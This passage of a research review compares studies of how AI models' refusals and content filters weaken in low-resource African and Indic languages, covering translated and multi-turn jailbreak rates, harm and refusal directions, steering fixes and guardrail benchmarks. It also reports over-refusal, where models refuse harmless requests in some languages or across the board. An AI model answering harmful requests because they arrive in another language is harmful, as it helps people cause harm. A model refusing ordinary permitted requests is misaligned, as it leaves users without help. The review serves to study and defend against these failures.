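The higher figure is similar to Deng and colleagues' results with the added English instruction. The rate therefore fell from at most about 17 percent in 2023 to 13 percent or less, though the later test used different translations and far fewer prompts.

Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations that spread a harmful goal over several messages. Harmful response rates were far higher in these conversations, but English was among the most vulnerable languages. The table shows the average rates, in percent, for machine-translated conversations and for conversations led by people. For the four African languages, these people were native speakers.

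| Language | Machine-translated (original text for English) | Led by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

The researchers attribute the low machine-translated rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu mainly to poor translation, since these languages also had more unrelated and nonsensical answers. But when people led the conversation, the rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. The people could adapt to each reply, and they tested only three of the seven models, so better translation probably explains only part of the increase in those two languages.

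### Why the results disagree

Two models appear in several of these studies, so results can be compared for the same model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds another test of Llama-3.1-8B, using 75 typed prompts each in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts and 35 to the 375 prompts in the other languages. The table lists unsafe response rates, in percent, from this and other studies.

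| Model | Study | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Anyanwu and colleagues | 34 | 11 (Yoruba) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dahir | 0 | 12 (Somali) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 0 | 9.3 (average of five) |
| GPT-4o Mini | Anyanwu and colleagues | 18 | 41 (Yoruba) |
| GPT-4o Mini | Marx and Dunaiski | 10 or less | 10 or less (each of four) |

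Llama's rates outside English are similar in all three studies, but its English rate is either 0 or 34 percent. This difference in English is the main reason the gap is positive in two studies and negative in the other. Translation and a shortage of training data cannot explain a difference in English, so it must come from the choice of prompts, the instructions given to the model or the scoring.

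The prompts are a likely cause. Dahir and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used public collections of openly dangerous requests, whereas more than half of Anyanwu and colleagues' prompts covered local matters such as ethnic stereotypes. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still repeat a stereotype. This difference could also help explain why GPT-4o Mini did so much worse in Anyanwu and colleagues' study than in Marx and Dunaiski's, though the languages also differ.

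#### Models

Models can respond differently to the same prompts. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on MultiJail, where each configuration was a model with particular settings for how much its answers vary. They ran each prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers.

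GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. In Grok's eight configurations without a reasoning step, the unsafe response rate was 35.4 percent in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this pattern, since the researchers classed only 2.2 percent of the Grok answers as failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the unsafe response rate by less than one percentage point.

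To separate possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, in which a pupil's chance of a right answer depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. For model j, prompt i and language L, they estimate:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i (A - D)\big), \qquad A = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A describes the model, where θ is its general safety and δ is how much that safety changes in language L. D is the difficulty of answering safely, where β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty this prompt has in this language. α measures how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

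Suppose a prompt about theft gets unsafe answers in Swahili. If one model does worse in Swahili on most prompts, δ captures the effect. If nearly all models do worse in Swahili, γ captures it. If they fail only on the theft prompt, perhaps because of a bad translation, τ captures it. By this measure, GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English than in it, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer outside English. Resource level alone is therefore not enough to predict how a given model will behave.

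Small open models show similar variation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives attack success rates for eight open models in many languages. In Bengali, the rates range from 0 percent for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 15.5 percent for Olmo-32B. Olmo's rate is 24.4 percent in Albanian but 2.8 percent in Amharic, which has less digital text than many European languages.

Some recent commercial models may have almost no gap on standard prompts. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received the maximum safety score of 1.00 on English prompts and on the full sample in four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on English prompts and 0.53 on the full sample. A quarter of the full sample is in English, so its average in the other three languages was about 0.49. The sample covers too few languages to show how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would respond in Somali or Yoruba.

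Developers still treat the problem as open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

#### Translation

Bad translation cannot explain the whole gap. Native speakers translated MultiJail and verified the Somali prompts, yet several models were less safe or refused less in those languages. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although native speakers confirmed that a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

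That small share may not apply to machine translation. MultiJail's translations are mostly good, so their quality could not have affected the results much. Machine translation quality varies much more across the 78 low-resource languages in Migone's study, which could not determine how much broken translations explained the ranking of the languages. Poor translation can also shift results in either direction. It can make a harmful request unintelligible, as Marx and Dunaiski suspect happened in isiXhosa, or remove the words that would have triggered a refusal.

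Tests written by speakers of a language would avoid some of these problems. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes such a collection, published in July 2026. It came from 320 participants, and a third of its tests are in Swahili. The organisers published no results for any model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 paper on four African languages, instead adapts translated prompts to local idiom and culture.

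#### Scoring

Llama-3.1-8B has an unsafe response rate of 12 percent in Somali when only harmful compliance is counted. The rate would be 93 percent if every answer that is not a refusal were counted as unsafe, even with the same model, prompts and translations.

The language in which a judge reads an answer also affects whether it is labelled harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared judgements of 163 Igbo answers with judgements of their English translations. The answers came from text models that could retrieve web pages. The judge labelled 46.6 percent of the answers harmful in Igbo and 57.1 percent harmful in translation. Translation changed 31 labels from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, so the difference between the totals understates how often the labels disagreed.

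Deng and colleagues had an AI judge read translated answers, while Marx and Dunaiski used human reviewers. If other judges behave like the one in the Igbo test, this choice alone could shift the measured rate of unsafe responses by about ten percentage points. A shift of that size is as large as many of the gaps in these studies, but far too small to explain the fall in Somali refusals.

Answers to the same prompt can also vary between runs, and Zhang and colleagues found more of this variation in low-resource languages than in English. A study that runs each prompt only once may therefore get different results if repeated, especially if it has only a few dozen prompts.

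These comparisons suggest that the studies disagree mainly because their models and tests differ. Prompt choice and scoring can change the size of the gap and sometimes its direction, and the same low-resource language can make one model less safe and another safer. Translation quality matters most for studies that rely on machine translation across many languages.

### Over-refusal in Indic languages

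Safety training can also make a model too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil and Urdu. More than 1.2 billion people speak these languages, but most of the languages have far less digital text and safety data than English. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls.

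GPT-4o labelled 50.5 percent of the 60,000 answers safe, 18.7 percent unsafe, 18.4 percent refusals and 12.4 percent ambiguous. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some models refused harmless prompts in lower-resource scripts or avoided politically sensitive subjects, while others gave unsafe answers. A Tamil speaker might therefore get no answer to an ordinary question about an election.

The overall refusal rate does not measure this directly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 27 percent of the 500 prompts, but some of those refusals were appropriate, since 51 prompts asked for harmful instructions. Many of the other prompts were questions or claims about sensitive subjects, where a careful answer may be more useful than a refusal. Grok-3 gave answers labelled safe to 84 percent of the prompts and refused very few.

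The models were also inconsistent. On average, only 12.8 percent of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. This sounds almost random, but agreement across 12 languages is a demanding test. If each translation had an independent 84 percent chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12 percent of the time:

$$0.84^{12} \approx 0.12$$

Some disagreements are harmless, because a refusal and a safe answer to the same dangerous request get different labels. Others may come from the judge, GPT-4o. In a check of 3,000 answers, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64, well above chance but far from perfect.

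An example in the paper is also hard to interpret. When a model was asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, the results were labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Under the paper's method, these labels describe the model's answers, so the worse answers were in English and Hindi. Yet Pattnayak and Chowdhuri present the example as a way around safeguards.

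Al Sahili and colleagues measured over-refusal by Qwen2.5-7B in the 11 languages they added. The rate was highest in Bengali, at 23.7 percent, but even the lowest rate, 13 percent, was about twice the English rate. All 11 differences from English were statistically significant. The model answered in the language of the prompt at least 94.6 percent of the time, so replies in the wrong language can explain only a small part of the increase.

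Over-refusal can also make a model look safe while making it less useful. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the open model gpt-oss-20B had an attack success rate of 0 in Bengali, but it refused many harmless requests in every language, including English. The paper attributes the low attack success rate to this broad refusal. The model's refusals in Bengali are therefore part of a general pattern, whereas Qwen2.5-7B refused more often outside English.

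## Why refusals learned in English can fail in other languages

A model may refuse a typed English request for help with a burglary but answer the same request in Pashto. One possible reason is a shortage of Pashto text in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns language from large text collections. If that is the reason, the model should also do badly on harmless Pashto requests, and training it on examples of refusals would help little until its Pashto improved.

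Another possibility is that the model learned Pashto well but its safety training included too little Pashto. It would then probably answer harmless questions competently and also help with the burglary in fluent Pashto. Adding a modest number of Pashto refusals to its safety training should close much of the gap.

Either shortage could affect whether the model recognises harm, meaning that its internal activity differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests. If it fails to recognise harm in Pashto, that difference should be small or missing. But the model might also recognise the burglary request as harmful without refusing it. Researchers should then be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its internal activity, even when it answers both, and strengthening the internal signal should restore refusals.

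These explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance can differ between languages. The studies that test them use typed requests, so they don't address why refusals weaken for speech.

Training results alone make it hard to tell whether safeguards fail in a language because it has too little pretraining text or too little safety data. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which training on human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues similarly reports that safety methods mainly help in languages with plenty of pretraining text. But those languages usually have more safety data too, and African languages often lack both.

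Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their Hausa study that a model learns which requests to refuse more easily than it learns the language needed to respond well. In such a case, more safety data cannot make up for missing pretraining text.

### Harm and refusal directions

A language model processes a request in layers. Each layer represents every piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers often record the activation at the last piece of text, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

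To find a harm direction, they compare average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use this formula:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Each μ is an average activation at the chosen layer. The double bars stand for length, so the division gives v a length of 1. A request's harm score is the dot product of its activation and v, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means the activation resembles those of harmful requests.

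A refusal direction compares what the model did, whatever the requests were about. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, calculate it from English requests that the model refused and ones that it answered:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

Suppose that activations contain only two numbers. In this invented example, the English averages are (6, 4) for harmful requests, (2, 1) for harmless ones, (4, 5) for refused ones and (4, 1) for answered ones. The two directions are:

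$$v = \frac{(4, 3)}{5} = (0.8,\ 0.6) \qquad r = \frac{(0, 4)}{4} = (0,\ 1)$$

The burglary request has the activation (5, 5) in English and (8, 1) in Pashto.

| Request | Harm score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 | 5 |
| Pashto | 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 7 | 1 |

If the model refuses whenever the refusal score is above 3, it refuses in English and answers in Pashto, even though the harm scores are the same in both languages.

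Some papers call the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests a "refusal direction" because changing activations along it can affect refusals, but it is a harm direction under the definitions above.

### Evidence that models recognise harm but do not refuse

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and calculated a harm direction for each language.

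In the middle layers, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. But the signal was stronger in English, where the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

The refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction. Their similarity did not exceed 0.10 at any layer, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. Kompella and Mahajan measured the harm direction while the model processed the request, and measured the refusal direction when it produced its verdict, so the difference in timing may account for some of this separation.

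Strengthening the harm signal at every step of the answer made Sarvam-30B refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful requests. The harm signal therefore influences refusals, and the model must have kept enough of the refusal mechanism to respond to it.

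It is less certain why a shared harm signal leads to fewer refusals in some languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised components, called experts. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. By the final layer, the overlap had fallen to two or fewer. Kompella and Mahajan found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they did not test whether it causes the gap in refusals.

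Sarvam-30B also has advantages in recognising harm. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and it reasons mostly in English script even when it answers in one of them. A general-purpose model trained on little Yoruba might be worse at recognising harm in Yoruba.

Aziz and colleagues tested more languages in three general models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). They calculated one harm direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9 percent in the high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in these six.

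The harm direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the six languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. But harmful requests had lower harm scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Suppose harmful requests score 7 on average in English and harmless ones 2, while the averages in Khmer are 4 and 1. The two groups remain distinct in Khmer, but a model that refuses only requests scoring above 5 will answer most of the harmful ones.

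Aziz and colleagues then adjusted the signal while the models were running. They used a small classifier, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, to determine when to strengthen it. The refusal rate for harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. Because 64 examples are too few to teach a model Khmer, the models must already have recognised many of the requests as harmful.

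Some harmful requests still got through after the harm signal was strengthened, for different reasons in each model. For Gemma, the classifier had missed 94 percent of these requests. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68 percent of them, so a weak harm signal explains only part of Qwen's problem.

### Evidence that the harm signal itself is weak

Ifebi and colleagues found two kinds of failure in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They machine-translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages and paired each prompt with a harmless one that differed by only a few words. For example, one pair was a request for a letter inciting violence and a request for a letter encouraging peace.

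In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, classifiers trained on the models' activations could usually tell the two versions apart, with an AUC of at least 0.85, but the models often failed to refuse the harmful one. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the activations encoded harm in these languages but did not shift far enough along the refusal direction to produce a refusal.

In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the late layers, so the models no longer clearly separated harmful from harmless requests. In Guaraní, an Indigenous language of South America, the two kinds of request overlapped at every layer. Strengthening the signal that separates them cannot restore refusals in a language where that signal is missing.

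The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the signals. In most cases they also classed the failure as mixed, meaning that both the harm and refusal signals were weak. Machine translation adds doubt, because one mistranslated word can remove the only difference between a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart.

Translation may not be the only reason the Yoruba result in *Minionese* differs from that of Aziz and colleagues, who could detect harm in Yoruba in two of the same models. Aziz and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so a model might separate them by topic or by a few familiar words. To separate the matched prompts in *Minionese*, a model has to understand the words that make a request harmful. Llama 3.1 8B probably struggles with this in Yoruba, since it understood few of the prompts in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues.

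#### The LoDNA results

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* introduced LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations and then wrote a second version of each prompt that suited local usage. The paper compares the harm signal in each language with the English signal. If d is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, the retained component for language L is:

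$$\text{retained component} = \frac{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_L}{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_{\text{English}}} \times 100$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, the difference is (4, 3) in English and (1, −0.5) in Hausa. The dot product of the two is 2.5, compared with 25 for English with itself, so Hausa retains 10 percent. A negative result means harmful prompts in that language score lower than harmless ones along the English direction. The table gives the percentages for the translated prompts at layer 16.

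| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 results are below 10 percent, and the locally adapted prompts show the same pattern. These figures describe how closely average activations match, not how often the models refused compared with English. A model's refusals can fall by more or less than its retained component does.

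The paper also estimated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry", which averaged about 1 percent across the four languages. Hausa had the highest probability, 3.57 percent, even though its retained component was close to zero in all three models. Swahili had a probability of 0.22 percent, although its retained component was high in Llama. The retained component is therefore a poor guide to which languages get more refusals.

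It may also understate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless prompts came from different datasets in different languages, with the Twi ones taken from a translation collection, so the calculated differences reflect topic and style as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language and found harm scores well above chance for Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen. Three of the four corresponding LoDNA results are negative. The choice of harmless prompts could explain much of this conflict, though the studies also used different harmful prompts and layers.

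The LoDNA paper concludes that the models encode harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusals. In one example, Mistral offers in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The main text presents this as proof that Mistral understood the request, but according to the note beside the example, its understanding was limited. The answer could therefore result from a failure to recognise harm, a failure to act on that recognition, or some of both.

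#### Differences between languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a direction calculated in one language could affect refusals in many others, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language it tested. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

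Without any change, the model failed to refuse 24.7 percent of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Strengthening the signal along the English harm direction reduced these rates to about 1, 41 and 43 percent. Ivanova concludes that the direction works across languages, but to different degrees.

The model also separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian. Belarusian has more language resources and is closely related to Russian, and either could help. Ivanova relied on Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations and was least confident about Bashkir, so translation errors may explain part of the difference.

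How closely a language's harm direction matches the English one also depends on the layer. In Bashkir, the two directions were almost at right angles at layer 30 but matched better at layers 35 to 40. In Tajik, they matched best around layers 20 to 25. A study that examines only one layer might therefore miss a signal that is present at other layers.

Results for Swahili can depend heavily on the test. In the LoDNA results for Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili has by far the highest retained component. But in *Minionese*, the same model separates harmful from harmless prompts less well in Swahili than in Turkish, Indonesian or Hindi. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6 percent of harmful Swahili prompts and only 0.8 percent of harmless ones, so it distinguished at least some harmful prompts from harmless ones and refused them.

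The strongest evidence that a model can detect harm in a request without refusing it comes from Sarvam-30B in Indian languages, where matched prompts and a direct change to the model both support this explanation. For Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, poor comprehension of the request is at least as likely an explanation. The cause remains uncertain for Twi and Hausa because the LoDNA study did not use comparable harmless prompts or change the harm signal.

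### Changing selected parts of a model

If a model already has the ability to avoid harmful answers in Bengali, a small change to the right components might be enough to bring it out. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tried this with four open models in 12 languages, including three low-resource ones (Bengali, Tamil and Telugu).

They first used simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, to find the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) that matter most in each language. They then adjusted these heads to make harmful answers less likely, changing about 3 percent of the model's parameters.

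On MultiJail, Banerjee and colleagues report that the unsafe response rate fell by 40 to 60 percent in high-resource languages, 30 to 50 percent in medium-resource ones and 15 to 30 percent in low-resource ones. They also write that rates in low-resource languages often started above 60 percent and rarely fell below 40. But in their own table, no unmodified model exceeds 52 percent in a low-resource language.

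A second version adjusts heads that matter in at least three quarters of the languages. The table gives its exact unsafe response rates, in percent, averaged across the four models.

| Languages | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (five) | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56 |
| Medium-resource (four) | 29.6 | 19.3 | 35 |
| Low-resource (three) | 25.6 | 17.4 | 32 |

On average, the low-resource languages benefited least in relative terms, but results varied widely. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 52 to 22 percent in Tamil but only from 34 to 32 percent in Bengali. On a second benchmark, XThreatBench, Phi-3.5 became less safe in five of the 12 languages, including Telugu, where its rate rose from 12 to 18 percent.

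Choosing attention heads by their role in language seems to help. Banerjee and colleagues' method produced lower unsafe response rates than one that changes a similar share of parameters without selecting language-related heads. This suggests that the selected heads influence harmful answers, and that part of the problem lies in components the models already have.

The study does not show that the models recognised harm in Bengali and failed to act on it. It measured harmful answers, so a drop could come from more refusals or from answers too poor to be harmful. Each model kept almost the same scores on two general tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, but the study reports only one score per test for each model, which would not reveal a loss of quality in Bengali alone.

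## Text content filters in low-resource languages

A guardrail can block a harmful Pashto request that the model itself would answer. But most guardrails are language models or smaller classifiers trained mainly on English, so they can fail in the same languages as the model. The results in this section all come from typed text, but they also matter for voice assistants that filter transcripts.

### How a text filter decides

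A guardrail needs a text to check and a policy that defines what is harmful. Some guardrails learn a fixed list of harm categories in training. Others take written rules together with each text, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. The output is either a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score. With a score, the developer sets a threshold t and blocks the text if:

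$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text, policy}) \geq t$$

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. A threshold that suits English can let harmful Yoruba requests through if they score lower than similar English ones, as happened with the harm scores inside language models.

The language of the policy can also change a guardrail's score. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three guardrails on chatbot answers to 30 asylum questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Farsi has far more digital text than most of the languages discussed below. Each guardrail scored every answer under an English policy and a Farsi translation of it. Glider's two scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by at least two points in 36 to 53 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. Glider scored each answer only once per policy,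 so some of these differences may be random. FlowJudge, another of the guardrails, was much more consistent but gave high scores to almost every answer.

### Precision, recall and F1

In this invented example, a filter checks 1,000 messages in English and 1,000 in Yoruba. In each language, 50 messages are harmful.

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positives, TP) | 45 | 10 |
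| Harmful, missed (false negatives, FN) | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives, FP) | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless, passed (true negatives, TN) | 940 | 945 |

The filter labels 98.5 percent of all messages correctly in English and 95.5 percent in Yoruba. Its accuracy in Yoruba is high even though it misses 80 percent of the harmful messages, because such messages are rare.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

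$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In English, precision is 82 percent, recall is 90 percent and F1 is 86 percent. In Yoruba, they are 67, 20 and 31 percent.

One weakness of F1 is that it depends on how much of the test is harmful. A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 67 percent if half the messages are harmful and 100 percent if all of them are. *BabelSafe* (2026), a test of multilingual guardrails, reports F1 alongside recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless text that a filter flags.

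Some studies instead use weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless text, weighted by how common each is. On a test with equal amounts of harmful and harmless text, random guessing scores about 50 percent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guardrail, points out that a filter can do well in English but much worse in other languages because its training never covered the difference between safe and unsafe text in those languages.

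### Guardrails and general models in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) tested guardrails in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Its ten categories of harm draw on an existing benchmark, company policies and work on AI safety in Africa. For each language, Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios set in countries where people speak that language, such as fraudsters posing as aid agencies in Goma. It then wrote two harmless and two harmful English prompts for each scenario. Google Translate translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three native speakers also labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. The dataset has about 2,000 prompts per language, half reserved for testing.

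Nearly half of the guardrails had a weighted F1 of 53.1 percent or less in the African languages, close to random guessing, even though the harmful prompts should be easy to recognise. The researchers had asked Grok to write both highly dangerous or illegal requests and benign ones. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guardrails more often flagged harmless ones.

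General language models usually did better when asked to label the same prompts. Commercial models made few errors of either kind, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, reached 90.6 percent. It is a general model with extra training on African-language text, which suggests that training on the language mattered more here than specialised safety training.

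Identifying the type of harm was harder. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had an average F1 of 54 percent across the ten categories, and no guardrail averaged more than 33 percent. The guardrails may have struggled partly because these categories differ from the ones they were trained on. No model scored above 17 percent on ethical and moral risk, a category that Azime and colleagues took from a paper on an African agenda for AI safety.

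#### Incidental non-assistance

Azime and colleagues also looked at how selected models answered the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers and labelled the accidentally safe ones, such as incoherent or off-topic replies, "incidental non-assistance".

Such answers were common in the African languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for handling risk in English but 32.2 in the African languages, while its score for language quality fell from 74.1 to 8.4. GPT-5.6 Luna's risk score barely changed, from 98.8 to 96.7. A text filter that checks answers would correctly pass many of Llama's because they contain nothing harmful. That would be little evidence of how well the filter would catch harmful answers from a model that could write them fluently in Twi.

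Safeguards also interfered with the evaluation. When the researchers tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, it failed to judge 36 percent of cases with unsafe African-language prompts, compared with 5 percent in English. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on almost none. Human reviewers agreed with 87 to 96 percent of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, though they checked its labels rather than assigning their own.

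#### Filters trained on AfriGuard

The researchers then trained their own filter, AfroXLMR-Guard, on AfriGuard and a larger set of synthetic English prompts about African countries. They report that the filter, which has 270 million parameters, competes with models up to 30 times larger. One of those models, ShieldGemma 9B, is a weak standard because it averaged only 53.1 percent in the African languages.

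A second classifier, which detects whether an answer is a refusal, had an F1 above 90 percent in the African languages, compared with less than 70 percent for an existing multilingual detector. However, the second classifier receives both the prompt and the answer, and in the AfriGuard data every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. It could therefore score well by recognising unsafe prompts, without learning to recognise refusals.

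The gain is clearer for Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model. After it was trained on AfriGuard's prompts and suitable answers, its weighted F1 for telling safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 percent. The test scenarios were new, but Grok and Google Translate produced both the training and test prompts, so the model might do less well on requests written by people.

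### Policies for African settings

A fixed list of harms may leave out what matters in a particular country. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails could apply more specific rules in ten African languages. It started from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5, not the experts, wrote the rules, producing five to eight from each question. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated everything.

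The table gives F1 in percent for some of the 15 models. In the middle column, only the conversation is in an African language.

| Model | All English | African conversation, English policy | Both African |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
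| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first four models are guardrails with fixed categories, so some of their scores may be low because those categories don't match GPT-5's rules. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard are also guardrails, but they can apply new rules. Llama and DeepSeek are general-purpose models.

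Each question produced one compliant and one violating conversation, so about half the test should be violations, and a filter that flagged everything would score about 67 percent. PolyGuard's steady scores of around 60 percent are below this baseline, so they do not indicate good multilingual performance. CultureGuard does no better than the baseline when the policy is also in an African language.

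Eleven of the 15 models did worse when the policy was translated along with the conversation. This suggests that developers should often keep the policy in English, even if the conversation is in Hausa or Zulu. Translation errors could explain some of the drop. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, the translated policies averaged 42.6 in Igbo and 54.3 in Yoruba before filtering, while the conversations scored above 92 in both. Abdullahi and colleagues removed pairs that scored below 70, but they checked that cut-off in only four languages, with one native speaker for each.

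### Indic languages, including six unseen in training

*IndicGuard* shows that a filter can benefit from training data in many related languages, even if most of the data are machine translations. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to extend an existing safety dataset to Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 25,000 examples in each language.

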